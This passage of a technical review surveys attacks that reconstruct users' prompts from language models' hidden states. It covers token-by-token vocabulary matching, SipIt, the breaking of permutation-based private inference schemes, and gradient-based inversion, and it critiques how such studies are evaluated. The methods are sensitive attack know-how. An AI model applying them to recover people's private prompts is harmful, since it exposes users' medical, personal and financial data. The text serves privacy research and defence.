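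Multiplying the accuracies of the parts to estimate accuracy on the whole assumes that errors are independent, which is sometimes a good assumption. In the clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered 94.2% of first names and 95.3% of last names. The product is 89.8%, very close to the 89.2% of full names they recovered. Errors in digits may not be independent. If accuracy is 80% at each of four positions, multiplying gives 41% for complete numbers, but the true figure could be as low as 20%, if no number has more than one error, or as high as 80%, if all the errors fall on the same numbers. A paper that reports per-digit accuracy should therefore also report how many complete numbers were recovered correctly.

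Tokenizers complicate the count. Some split a number into single digits, while Llama 3's takes up to three digits at a time, so "5820" becomes "582" and "0". Leaving aside any tokens for spaces, the same reconstruction then has different scores:

- With each number as one token, both number tokens are wrong and token accuracy is 18/20, or 90%.
- With groups of up to three digits, one of the three number tokens is right and token accuracy is 19/21, or 90.5%.
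- With single digits, four of the six number tokens are right and token accuracy is 22/24, or 91.7%.

The eavesdropper has learned the same thing in each case. Tokenization also affects the formula, because one wrong token can change three digits at once. Digit errors within a group are therefore not independent, so k should be the number of tokens rather than digits. For a four-digit number split into two tokens, 90% accuracy per token gives 81% accuracy for the whole number, whereas setting k to four would give 66%.

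### What a credible result has to rule out

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how well someone could do without the hidden states. For a random digit, chance is 10%, and for a random four-digit number it is 0.01%. Most real facts are not evenly distributed, so for categories such as sex or education, the right comparison is guessing the most common answer in the training data every time. For ages, it is guessing the median, because no other constant guess gives a lower mean absolute error on the data the median comes from. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed-size memory that some newer models keep alongside their ordinary cache. In its data, guessing the median age every time was within five years for 24% of people. A different constant might do better on that measure, since the best guess is the middle of the ten-year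 range containing the most people, which need not be the median.

Researchers compare recovered text with what a language model can guess without the leak. For example, "years old" is easy to guess after "I am 41", but 5820 is not. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* had a GPT-2 model guess sentences from their first word and the preceding conversation. The guesses had a ROUGE-1 of 23%, against 60% to 72% for the attack, and an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the true sentences. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) makes the comparison more direct by running the same attacker with and without the embedding.

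Other controls apply to probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to read one property from a hidden state. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, trained probes to read the digits of a four-digit PIN placed in a model's instructions. They repeated the training with shuffled labels, so that the PINs no longer matched the states. Accuracy fell to 13.5%, near the 10% expected by chance. High accuracy with shuffled labels would probably have meant that test data had leaked into the training set.

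Shuffling does not catch every shortcut. If older patients wrote longer prompts, a probe could predict age from prompt length, and shuffling would destroy that link along with the real one. A better check for such shortcuts is to use states from prompts without the secret, which gave an accuracy of 4.2% in the PIN study. Fu and colleagues used a stricter version for a private fact mentioned early in a conversation. They replaced the fact, kept the later conversation and the exact number of tokens the same, and scored the probe against the original answer. Accuracy was close to chance.

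The test values should also be new. A probe trained on 5820 may identify that number without being able to decode any other. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained on 90 PINs and tested on 30 different ones. There are too few possible ages to hold many back, so the test should at least use different people and wording. States from the same text resemble each other, so they should not be split between training and test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the states from one question in the same set, so that no probe is tested on a chain of reasoning used to train it.

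That resemblance also affects confidence intervals. Suppose a study has n measurements in all, m for each secret, and ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same secret. They carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 PINs and 14 states for each, n is 420. If ρ is 0.5, these are worth 56 independent measurements, and if ρ is 1 they are worth only 30.

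The PIN study appears to have this problem. It reports 97.8% accuracy for the first digit, with a 95% interval of 95.9% to 98.9%. An interval that narrow requires about 400 independent trials, but the study had only 30 test PINs. If the probe had got 29 of 30 right, the same method (the Wilson interval) would give roughly 83% to 99%. The result would still be far above chance, but much less precise than the reported interval suggests. Fu and colleagues handle this better in one of their age experiments, where they treat each person as one unit. They calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling people from the test group, along with all their measurements.

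Choosing the best of many results also inflates accuracy. The 97.8% comes from the probe that scored highest on the test PINs. In a model with 36 layers, if every probe guessed independently at random, there would be a 61% chance that at least one got 7 or more of 30 digits right, which is at least 23% accuracy where chance is 10%. The real effect is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers make similar guesses, and it could not produce a result near 97.8%. But it could easily make a weak result look real unless the researchers choose the layer on one group of secrets and measure accuracy on another.

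## Exact recovery by testing one token at a time

An eavesdropper who knows the model's weights and has the state at every position can recover a prompt without training a decoder. Each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the eavesdropper can run every possible first token through the model and keep the one whose state matches the first observed state. The eavesdropper then tests every possible second token with the first one in place, and repeats this for the rest of the prompt.

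For example, a toy model has three tokens, "my", "chest" and "hurts", with the embeddings 1, 2 and 4. Its only layer adds to each embedding the average of that embedding and all earlier ones. The prompt "my chest hurts" then produces the states 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and 4 + 2.33 = 6.33. The eavesdropper sees these three numbers and compares them with the states each candidate would produce.

| Position | Recovered so far | State if "my" | State if "chest" | State if "hurts" | Observed state |
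|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | my | 2.00 | 3.50 | 6.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | my chest | 2.33 | 3.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

Only one candidate fits in each row. The eavesdropper needs at most nine tests, although the three tokens can form 27 prompts of this length. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the limit is T × V tests instead of V^T.

The result doesn't depend on how easy the text is to guess. The eavesdropper checks each token against its hidden state, whether the token is part of an account number or a predictable phrase like "years old", and recovers both correctly if the states are far enough apart. The eavesdropper needs either the states from the first position onwards or prior knowledge of how the prompt begins.

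### Allowing for small differences between runs

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) made this attack work on full-size models. Their paper, *Hidden No More*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML and also proposes a defence called Cascade.

The toy example assumes that the eavesdropper's own run reproduces the observed states exactly. On graphics cards it usually doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics card divides a long sum among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Different hardware and software settings add to the variation, and the eavesdropper may not know which were used.

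Thomas and colleagues therefore accept the first candidate whose state is less than a threshold distance ε from the observed one. They use the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two states. If no candidate passes, they take the nearest one.

A threshold that is too high lets wrong tokens through. If two tokens matched at every position of a 50-token prompt, an eavesdropper following up both would end up with 2^50, or about 10^15, possible prompts. The group set the threshold ε separately for each layer using 50 sample prompts, which an eavesdropper could also do. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best values ranged from 0.6 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 26. Even 156 is strict, since it allows an average difference of only 0.04 for each of the 4,096 numbers in a state.

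Two shortcuts cut the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. First, a proposal model, which in these experiments was the attacked model itself, ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next, given the tokens recovered so far. Testing tokens in this order finds a match after about 100 candidates on average, while an arbitrary order would take half the vocabulary. Second, the attack stores the keys and values for the recovered prefix and reuses them for every candidate, so each test processes only one new position. In a trial with 10 prompts, this reuse made the attack about 20 times faster.

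The main test used 1,000 passages of educational web text, cut to at most 50 tokens, and states from six layers of each model. With Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, the attack recovered every prompt exactly at all six layers, including the last. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it recovered every prompt at layers 1 to 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26.

The worst result, at layer 26 of Llama, was three failures in 1,000 prompts. If each failure began with one wrong token, that is about six errors per 100,000 tokens. If errors are independent and occur at the same rate in longer prompts, the attack would recover a 4,000-token prompt exactly about 79% of the time. This is a long extrapolation, since the longest prompts the group mentions are a few with more than 200 tokens. The attack recovered nearly all of these prompts.

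The failures mostly involved unexpected formatting, such as line breaks and hyphens. The proposal model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's distance was already below ε, so the attack accepted it without testing the right token, which was usually closer. Accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high" sometimes caused the same problem, but grammatical ones such as "he had had an operation" did not. The states could still be told apart, so testing the whole vocabulary and keeping the nearest token would have avoided these errors, but it would have required much more computation.

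Larger models don't seem to offer much protection. In a smaller test with ten prompts per model, the attack took an average of 69 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B and 124 seconds on Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary of 256,000 tokens is twice as large. On Gemma-2-27B, it took 304 seconds with the threshold ε set to 30, but only 124 seconds with ε = 40. When ε is too low, even the right token can fail the test, and the attack then searches the whole vocabulary before it picks the nearest candidate. Vocabulary size and the choice of threshold affected the time more than the number of parameters did.

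### SipIt and its noise guarantee

SipIt, the algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, also tests tokens one at a time, but it uses the observed state to order the candidates and doesn't need a language model's guesses about the next word.

The eavesdropper can feed the model a vector e that isn't the embedding of any token. SipIt puts such a vector in the unknown position, after the recovered prefix, and computes the gradient of

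½ ‖F(e) − h‖²,

where h is the observed state and F(e) is the state that e produces. The gradient gives the direction in which to change e so that F(e) moves closer to h. SipIt takes a step in that direction and tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to e. If the token doesn't match, SipIt takes another step and tries again. After every 50 candidates, it moves e to the nearest untried token's embedding to keep the search stable. A misleading gradient costs time but not accuracy, because a token still has to match the observed state before SipIt accepts it.

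The algorithm comes with a guarantee for states that contain some error. Let Δ be the margin between candidates after the true prefix. Under the assumptions of the injectivity theorem, SipIt recovers the exact prompt with probability one, in at most T × V tests, if at every position

error ≤ ε < Δ/2.

The right token always passes, because the error is at most ε. No other token can pass, because two candidates within ε of the observed state would be at most 2ε apart, and the smallest distance between any two candidates is greater than 2ε.

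In the toy model, the closest candidates at position 3 are "my" and "chest", whose states are 1.33 apart, so any error below 0.67 is safe. This limit is cautious because the true token, "hurts", is 2.67 from the nearest other candidate. An eavesdropper who picked the nearest candidate would still be right with an error of up to 1.33.

The guarantee does not give the size of the margin Δ in a given model. Nikolaou and colleagues treat Δ as unknown in practice and suggest two ways to choose ε. The eavesdropper can start with a small ε and raise it only when no token passes, or set ε using states from text they already know.

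The main experiment used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random sequences. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The same algorithm also recovered every prompt when it tested candidates in random order, but it took 3,890 seconds, about 139 times as long. The standard deviation of SipIt's times was 36 seconds, more than the average, so some prompts must have taken much longer than others.

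Exhaustive search could probably run faster than the 3,890 seconds reported for random order. On average, a random order reaches the right token after testing half of GPT-2's vocabulary, or about 500,000 tests for 20 tokens. Each test therefore took roughly 8 milliseconds, which suggests that the program ran them one at a time. A graphics card can test many candidates at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared SipIt with HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to search for useful prompts. HardPrompts ran for an average of 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing. This is weak evidence of SipIt's strength, because HardPrompts was designed for models that link images and text, and the group had to adapt it for this task.

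SipIt also worked on larger models with 4-bit weights. With 50 prompts of 10 tokens each, it recovered every token from Mistral-7B in an average of 112 seconds and from Llama-3.1-8B in 549 seconds. It tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. In a separate test with ordinary weights, it again recovered every token and tested about the same share of the vocabulary.

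The paper presents the 4-bit runs as a test of robustness to noise, but they test this only if the eavesdropper's copy of the model differs from the one that produced the states. If both copies use the same 4-bit weights, the candidate states change along with the observed ones, and there is little noise to tolerate. When Thomas and colleagues quantised Gemma-2-2B, their best ROUGE-L score for any layer fell from 1.00 to 0.89 with 8-bit weights and 0.88 with 4-bit weights.

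### How the two methods compare

In Thomas and colleagues' pseudocode, the search stops at the first candidate whose distance is below ε, just as SipIt does, and goes through the whole vocabulary only if no candidate passes. Stopping early caused the errors with line breaks and hyphens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrongly write that the method "must score all vocabulary tokens before committing".

Nikolaou and colleagues are right that the earlier method has no formal guarantee of exactness, but their own proof also applies to it if the margin and the error are both measured by L1 distance. The proof holds for any order that tries each token once, and a language model's ranking is such an order.

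The failed prompts didn't meet the guarantee's condition. In those cases, the states for a wrong token and the right one were both within ε of the observed state, so they were less than 2ε apart and ε was more than half the margin. SipIt could make the same mistake with the same threshold. Its perfect scores are encouraging, but they come from far fewer prompts, mostly on GPT-2.

The main practical difference between the methods is the order in which they test candidate tokens. For ordinary text, ranking candidates with a language model seems better, since it needed about 100 candidates per token and no gradients. Thomas and colleagues report an average of 69 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B in a test with 100-token prompts, while SipIt took 549 seconds for 10 tokens on the 4-bit version. The hardware may have differed, and 4-bit weights can slow a model down, but the gap is large.

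Random text should favour SipIt, because a language model can't predict random tokens, and ranking candidates by its predictions would be little better than trying them in an arbitrary order. In a test on GPT-2 with 100-token prompts, SipIt had perfect accuracy and took 107 seconds for random sequences, 129 seconds for Wikipedia sentences and 146 seconds for text from GPT-2's training data. This advantage could matter for passwords and cryptographic keys. It should matter less for an age or an account number, because when a number is likely to come next, a model will tend to rank number tokens first, and Llama 3 needs only 1,110 tokens to cover every group of up to three digits.

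### States in scrambled order

Private-computation schemes such as PermLLM can work with shuffled states because some calculations don't depend on the order of the numbers. An activation function, for example, treats each number separately, so a server can apply it to shuffled numbers and someone who knows the original order can restore it in the results.

If the states form a table with one row per token and one column per entry, a scheme can shuffle the rows, the numbers within each row, or both. Thomas and colleagues examined three schemes:

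- PermLLM shuffles the numbers within each row, differently for each row, and then shuffles the rows. It does this for steps such as layer normalisation, which need all the numbers of a row together.
- STIP involves a model developer, a server and a user. The developer gives the server a copy of the weights in shuffled order and gives the user the matching permutation. The user shuffles the entries of each embedding before sending it, and the server runs the whole model on shuffled vectors.
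- Centaur has the same three parties. In STIP, the permutations cancel when the server multiplies queries by keys, which exposes the true attention scores. Centaur protects most of the attention calculation by splitting values into random-looking shares, but still reveals shuffled states at the non-linear steps.

Shuffled rows are easy to put back in order because only one state depends on the first token alone, only one depends on just the first two, and so on. The eavesdropper compares each candidate for the first token with every row, removes the row that matches, and then compares candidates for the second token with the remaining rows.

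This requires states to differ across positions as well as between candidates for the same position. In the toy model, suppose the eavesdropper receives 6.33, 2.00 and 3.50 in that order. Among the first-token candidates, only "my" matches a row exactly. At the second position, "chest" matches 3.50 exactly, but "hurts" would give 6.50, which is only 0.17 from 6.33, the state at position 3. With a threshold of 0.2, the eavesdropper could wrongly accept "hurts".

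If the entries are shuffled, the eavesdropper sorts the entries of the candidate and observed states before comparing them. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a plain-language account of the attack by the same group (Pal, Choi and colleagues), gives the example of a candidate state [0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1] and an observed state [0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3]. Both become [−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6] when sorted, so they match. If a scheme shuffles both rows and entries, the eavesdropper sorts the entries within every row and compares each candidate with all the remaining rows.

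The table shows the percentage of 1,000 prompts that the attack recovered perfectly. The figures come from *Vocabulary Matching Attack on Large Language Models Hidden States*, a code repository by Ritual, the researchers' employer.

| Layer | Rows: Gemma | Rows: Llama | Entries: Gemma | Entries: Llama | Both: Gemma | Both: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
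| 6 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 99.8 | 100 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| 26 | 99.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 97.6 |

Thomas and colleagues expected shuffling both rows and entries to be the hardest case, and say the results confirmed this. That is true for Llama, but for Gemma the attack did slightly better at layers 21 and 26 when both were shuffled than when only the entries were. This may be due to chance or to the separately tuned thresholds. Shuffling barely reduced the success rate.

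The group concludes that all three schemes are insecure. The experiments support this most directly when the party receiving the shuffled states also knows the weights. Each scheme has a feature that complicates this conclusion.

In *PermLLM*, the user receives the shuffled values, not the model provider. *PermLLM* says that its scheme therefore "naturally avoids such attacks", and it is true that users learn nothing by recovering their own prompts. But the attack is a threat if another party processes the shuffled values, as could happen if a user delegates that step to a second server.

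STIP and Centaur keep the embedding table from the server, so the server can't compute candidate states directly. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways around this. Gemma and many other models use the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score the next token, and the server already holds a shuffled copy of that matrix. The server can work out how the two shuffles are related by sorting the matrix's vectors and comparing them with the user's sorted embeddings. For other models, the server can collect embeddings from many requests until they cover enough of the vocabulary.

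The server may still not know which word each embedding stands for. The problem is then a substitution cipher, in which each word always has the same code. Counting how often each code appears will usually break it if there is enough text. *DeepInvert* (2026), a later paper on attacking disguised hidden states, also describes a shuffled vocabulary as limited protection by itself, because an attacker can often match the embeddings to public ones.

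The first method requires sorted embeddings to be unique, and Thomas and colleagues checked that they are in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. However, their 1,000-prompt tests used models with known weights. Their argument against STIP and Centaur when the model is private is plausible, but they did not test it end to end.

### Why the schemes seemed secure

All three schemes relied partly on there being too many permutations to try. A list of 4,096 numbers has more than 10^13,000 possible orders, and *PermLLM* gives a lower bound of 2^117 for its shuffled attention scores. These counts are correct, but the eavesdropper doesn't need to find the permutation, because sorting the numbers gives the same list whatever order they were in and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

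Sorting a hidden state's values discards information but leaves enough to identify a token. A Llama-3.1-8B state has 65,536 bits, and the order of its values accounts for at most log₂(4,096!), or about 43,000, of them. The sorted list can still hold more than 22,000 bits, while identifying the next token takes only 17.

*PermLLM* considered an attack that matches inputs to the set of shuffled values, but assumed it would take exponential computing power because the attacker would have to go through all possible inputs. That would be true if the attacker had to guess the whole prompt at once, but with causal attention and separate rows, the attacker can check one token at a time.

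*CENTAUR* (2024) points out that a random permutation leaves less than 0.13% of the entries in place when a state has more than 768 entries. This is because a random permutation leaves one entry in place on average, whatever the length of the list, and 1/768 is 0.13%. The figure is irrelevant to an attack that ignores the positions of the entries. The paper also tested several reconstruction attacks, one of which recovered over 90% of the private data from unshuffled intermediate results. The attacks did much worse on shuffled results, but they did nothing to undo or get around the shuffling, so their poor results are weak evidence about an attack that does.

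STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a statistic from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. According to the theorem, transforming a vector with a random matrix and shuffling the result gives an average distance correlation with the original no higher than that of a single random weighted sum of the vector's entries. The schemes' designers inferred that shuffled states reveal less than one number would, and that nobody could reconstruct the input from one number.

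Thomas and colleagues object to several steps in this argument. One number can reveal a lot about the next token when there are only 128,000 possibilities. They prove that for two states with 4,096 entries each, random weighted sums differ by at least 1/64 of the states' L1 distance with a probability of at least 32%. A single sum can therefore separate two states, but the proof is far from guaranteeing that it would separate one token from all the others, and the group did not test such an attack.

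Distance correlation is also a poor guide to whether someone can reconstruct a value. The group proves that a pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another pair and still allow better reconstruction. The example in the proof is rather artificial, because one variable is always so close to zero that guessing zero is accurate enough, but it shows that a low distance correlation does not by itself make a scheme secure.

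The more important objection for the attack is that the theorem describes an average over random matrices applied to one vector, whereas a trained transformer has particular weights. The theorem also leaves out attention, which links each token's state to the earlier ones and so allows the eavesdropper to recover the prompt in order.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) presents a later scheme, AloePri, and includes vocabulary matching among the attacks it analyses.

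Thomas and colleagues did not break a full shuffle, in which any number can move to any row and column. A full shuffle hides which numbers belong to the first token, so the eavesdropper has no single state to sort and compare. PermLLM uses one for its activation functions, but other steps reveal states with their rows intact, so the full shuffle doesn't protect the scheme as a whole.

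## Recovery by optimising a guessed input

An eavesdropper who knows the weights can also search for all the tokens at once. The eavesdropper feeds the model made-up vectors in place of real tokens and adjusts them by gradient descent until they produce the observed hidden states. Gradient descent is possible because the vectors can take any value, and the eavesdropper turns them into tokens only at the end.

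Let F stand for the layers that produced the states, h for the observed states at all positions, and v for a list of guessed embeddings, one per position. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fill v with starting values, such as zeros or the embeddings of random tokens.
2. Run v through the layers to get F(v).
3. Measure the distance to the observed states with a loss, usually L(v) = ‖F(v) − h‖².
4. Take a small step that lowers the loss, v ← v − η∇L(v), where η is the step size, and go back to step 2.
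5. After a few thousand rounds or more, replace each vector in v with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The toy model's tokens "my", "chest" and "hurts" have the embeddings 1, 2 and 4. The prompt "my chest hurts" produces the states 2, 3.5 and 6.33. The search below starts with all values at zero and uses a step size of 0.1.

| Steps taken | Guessed embeddings | Loss | Nearest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
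| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 56.4 | my my my |
| 1 | 1.57, 1.47, 1.69 | 11.0 | chest my chest |
| 2 | 1.37, 1.83, 2.51 | 4.3 | my chest chest |
| 3 | 1.21, 1.98, 3.02 | 1.7 | my chest hurts |

After three steps, the third guess is still almost a whole unit too low, but rounding removes the remaining error and gives the right tokens. The example is easy because the toy layer only adds and averages, so the loss has a single lowest point that every starting value leads to. A transformer's loss is much less regular.

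### Why the search gets stuck in deep layers

Most values of v are not the embedding of any token. Some of them still produce states close to h, and the loss can have a local minimum there, where every small step increases the loss although a lower value exists elsewhere. Qu and colleagues found that a search from random starting values tended to end in such a minimum, with vectors far from the true embeddings. Rounding these vectors to tokens gives meaningless text. More layers make the problem worse, because each one adds non-linear operations.

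The gradient also becomes harder to use. By the chain rule, it is the mismatch between F(v) and h multiplied by one matrix of derivatives for every layer between the observed states and the input. If each of eight layers made it 32 times larger, it would grow by a factor of about 10^12. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of roughly that size at layer 8 of Llama 2. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so size alone should do little harm. The huge gradients more likely indicate a loss so steep that the downhill direction changes within a single step.

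An older approach gave every vocabulary entry a weight at each position, turned the weights into shares that add up to one, and used the resulting average of all the embeddings as the guess. Qu and colleagues proved that the gradient for these weights nearly vanishes. If the entries of the embedding table are random draws with standard deviation σ, the gradients for all the weights at one position add up, with high probability, to no more than 4σ times the length of the gradient for the embedding. In Llama-7B, σ is about 0.025 and that length is usually below 5, so the total is usually below 0.5, an average of less than 0.00002 for each of the 32,000 weights. In their test, this approach recovered 0.4% of tokens at layer 4 and none at layers 8 and 16. Newer attacks adjust the embeddings directly.

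### Embedding Recovery and Token Basis Selection

Dong and colleagues, who presented their work at USENIX Security in August 2025, use one method for shallow layers and another for deep ones. The shallow-layer method, Embedding Recovery, follows the five-step procedure, starting from zeros and running for up to 50,000 optimisation steps. It then picks the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the guess. The optimised vectors sometimes grew longer than real embeddings and led to the wrong tokens, so the group also tried a penalty that keeps the guesses statistically similar to the embedding table.

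For deep layers, Token Basis Selection writes the guess as

v = α · arctan(zB),

where B is a fixed orthogonal matrix calculated from the embedding table, and the search adjusts the coefficients z. With α = 5/π, no entry of v can go beyond ±2.5. Dong and colleagues say that this reduces the search for one token from more than 120,000 variables to about 4,000. That is true compared with the older approach, but Embedding Recovery also has only 4,096 variables per token. An orthogonal matrix rotates a vector without changing its length, so B can't shrink the gradient either. The improvement probably comes from the limit on the entries, or from the way AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately, behaves in rotated coordinates.

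The main test used Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens.

| Method | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2% | 74.9 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9% | 72.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6% | 77.4 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1% | 59.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3% | 65.5 |
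| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0% | 32.7 |

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery still found most of the tokens, but nearly every recovered prompt contained some nonsense. By layer 16, its F1 had fallen to 7.6% on a sample of 200 prompts.

Token Basis Selection had a higher F1 at layer 24 than at layer 16, so its performance did not decline steadily with depth. At layer 16, Russian and Korean tokens often replaced English words, and the search stopped improving after 20,000 steps. At layer 24, it continued to improve until step 30,000. Dong and colleagues could not explain the difference, but it suggests that the scores depend on how the search happens to go as well as on what the states contain.

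Two attacks that don't use hidden states did about as well on the same prompts. The method of Morris, Zhao and colleagues, which uses only next-token probabilities, had an exact match of 25.4% and an F1 of 75.2%. Another, which uses only the model's written output, had an exact match of 16.2% and an F1 of 75.9%. Both had the advantage of training on similar prompts, which Token Basis Selection doesn't need. Even so, the server has a hidden state for every token, so Token Basis Selection must leave much of the information in the deeper layers' states unused.

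The tests on long prompts used the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections. The best settings gave an F1 of 97.9% for messages to mental-health counsellors, 96.7% for medical questions, and 92.1% and 94.5% for two sets of programming tasks. The 4,112-token medical prompt had an F1 of 86.9%, which leaves about 540 tokens wrong or missing. These scores are higher than those for short prompts at the same depth, but the models and settings differed, so the results don't show that long prompts are easier to recover.

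Some errors were easy to overlook. In one 384-token counselling message, the method recovered "friend" as "boyfriend". A mistake like this barely affects F1, but it could badly mislead someone reading a message about a family dispute. The embedding of "friend" was the third closest to the optimised vector, and Dong and colleagues suggest keeping several candidates for each position instead of only the nearest.

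The attack is sensitive to its settings. Making the steps five times larger reduced F1 from 90.6% to 78.5% on the counselling messages, and from 76.2% to 49.6% on one set of programming tasks. Cosine distance worked better than squared distance for Llama 3, but squared distance mostly worked better for Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. With squared distance, the attack on Qwen2.5-Coder exactly recovered 64% of the longest prompts in one programming collection and 50% in the other, so its failure to recover any long Llama 3 prompts exactly is not a general limit. Dong and colleagues suspect that the bias terms in Qwen's attention make its states easier to invert, but testing this would require training a comparable Llama model with such terms.

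In a small test, the size of Llama-3.3-70B did not protect it from the attack. With the larger steps, F1 on counselling messages was 88.3%, against 78.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the attack took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory. The standard error was 5.2 points, and on one prompt the loss diverged and F1 fell to 72.9%.

### Checking the tokens against the states

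Qu and colleagues change both parts of the procedure. First, they add a term to the loss that pulls each guessed vector towards its nearest real embedding:

L(v) = ‖F(v) − h‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖².

Here E(t) is the embedding of token t, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The eavesdropper doesn't know the true embeddings, but knows that each one is in the table. In the toy example, the term would draw the guess of 3.02 towards 4. The attack also keeps every entry of v within the range found in the embedding table. The paper sets λ to 0.1 by default, which is odd, because its tests only went up to 0.01, where accuracy had already begun to fall.

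Second, the attack tests a shortlist of tokens for each position instead of automatically accepting the one nearest to the optimised vector. The shortlist combines the ten tokens nearest to the vector with the ten that a language model, Llama-7B, predicts are most likely to come next. The attack appends each candidate to the tokens recovered so far, runs the sequence through the layers, and keeps the candidate whose state is closest to the observed state. The exact attacks use the same token-by-token testing, but this attack tests at most 20 candidates per position instead of searching the whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Qu and colleagues considered the full search intractable, but Thomas and colleagues later made it practical by testing likely tokens first.

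The main experiment simulated four participants sharing the 80 layers of Llama-65B. The attacker was last in the chain and had to invert 60 layers. On 150 airline reviews, the attack recovered 88.4% of tokens, and both changes to the procedure contributed to this result. The best earlier method, a decoder trained to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding, recovered 22.8%.

| Search | Choice of token | Token accuracy | Named entities recovered |
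|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nearest embedding | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| With the extra term | Nearest embedding | 54.9% | 19.0% |
| Plain | Shortlist checked against states | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| With the extra term | Shortlist checked against states | 88.4% | 66.1% |

The paper also reports that the correct token was among the ten nearest to the optimised vector 69.4% of the time, and among the language model's ten suggestions 30.2% of the time. It was on at least one list 89.5% of the time, so it was seldom on both. The search performs poorly on punctuation and words such as "of", which a language model can often predict from context.

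When the correct token was on the shortlist, the attack chose it 99.2% of the time, so the states after 60 layers still distinguished it from the alternatives. Nearly all the errors therefore came from shortlists that left it out. A longer shortlist could correct most of them, though in the paper's experiments, going from ten tokens to 20 on each list made a negligible difference.

In both of the paper's printed examples, the errors were mostly near the beginning of the prompt, where people often introduce themselves. This is perhaps because the language model has little preceding text there. In one review, flight "JP650" became "pp250", "28th August" became "8th August", and the next sentence began with "We" instead of "It". The attack then recovered the rest of a long paragraph perfectly. The wrong tokens altered all the later states that the attacker computed, but the right candidate was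 still the closest match.

Results were similar for other models and kinds of text. Token accuracy on airline reviews was 92.8% for Llama-2-70B and 88.9% for OPT-66B, an earlier Meta model. With Llama-65B, the attack recovered 92.0% of tokens and 96.7% of named entities in medical texts. *PANOPTICON* (2026) presents a dataset of prompts containing personal information and adapts the attack to show how researchers could use the data.

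Qu and colleagues also tested models that users had customised with LoRA, where the attacker knows the public model but not the corrections to earlier participants' layers. The attack first sets the unknown corrections to zero and recovers a draft of the prompt. It then keeps that text fixed, adjusts the corrections to fit the observed states, and repeats the two steps. Token accuracy was 85.4% for Guanaco-65B, a chatbot based on Llama, and about 90% for two smaller models. However, the corrections may have changed the states so little that an attacker could have recovered much of the text using the public weights alone.

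### A simpler attack on the early layers

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and colleagues argue that inversion is easier than the earlier attacks suggest. Their attack, ActInv, adds little to the basic five-step procedure. It starts from the embeddings of random tokens, minimises cosine distance for 2,000 steps and picks the nearest embedding for each position. It uses no second language model and doesn't check candidates against the states.

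They tested it on general questions and medical dialogues with ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, and report token precision and recall above 98% in nearly all cases. Every Qwen3 model met that mark, but nine of the 16 figures for Falcon3 were below 98%, and the lowest was 92.1%.

All these results come from the first five layers, a realistic place to split a model if the user's device is a phone. They are weak evidence of what a participant further down the chain could recover. Qu and colleagues ran a plain search with nearest-embedding rounding on Llama-65B. It was much like ActInv, apart from its starting values and distance measure, and it recovered only 38.5% of tokens after 60 layers.

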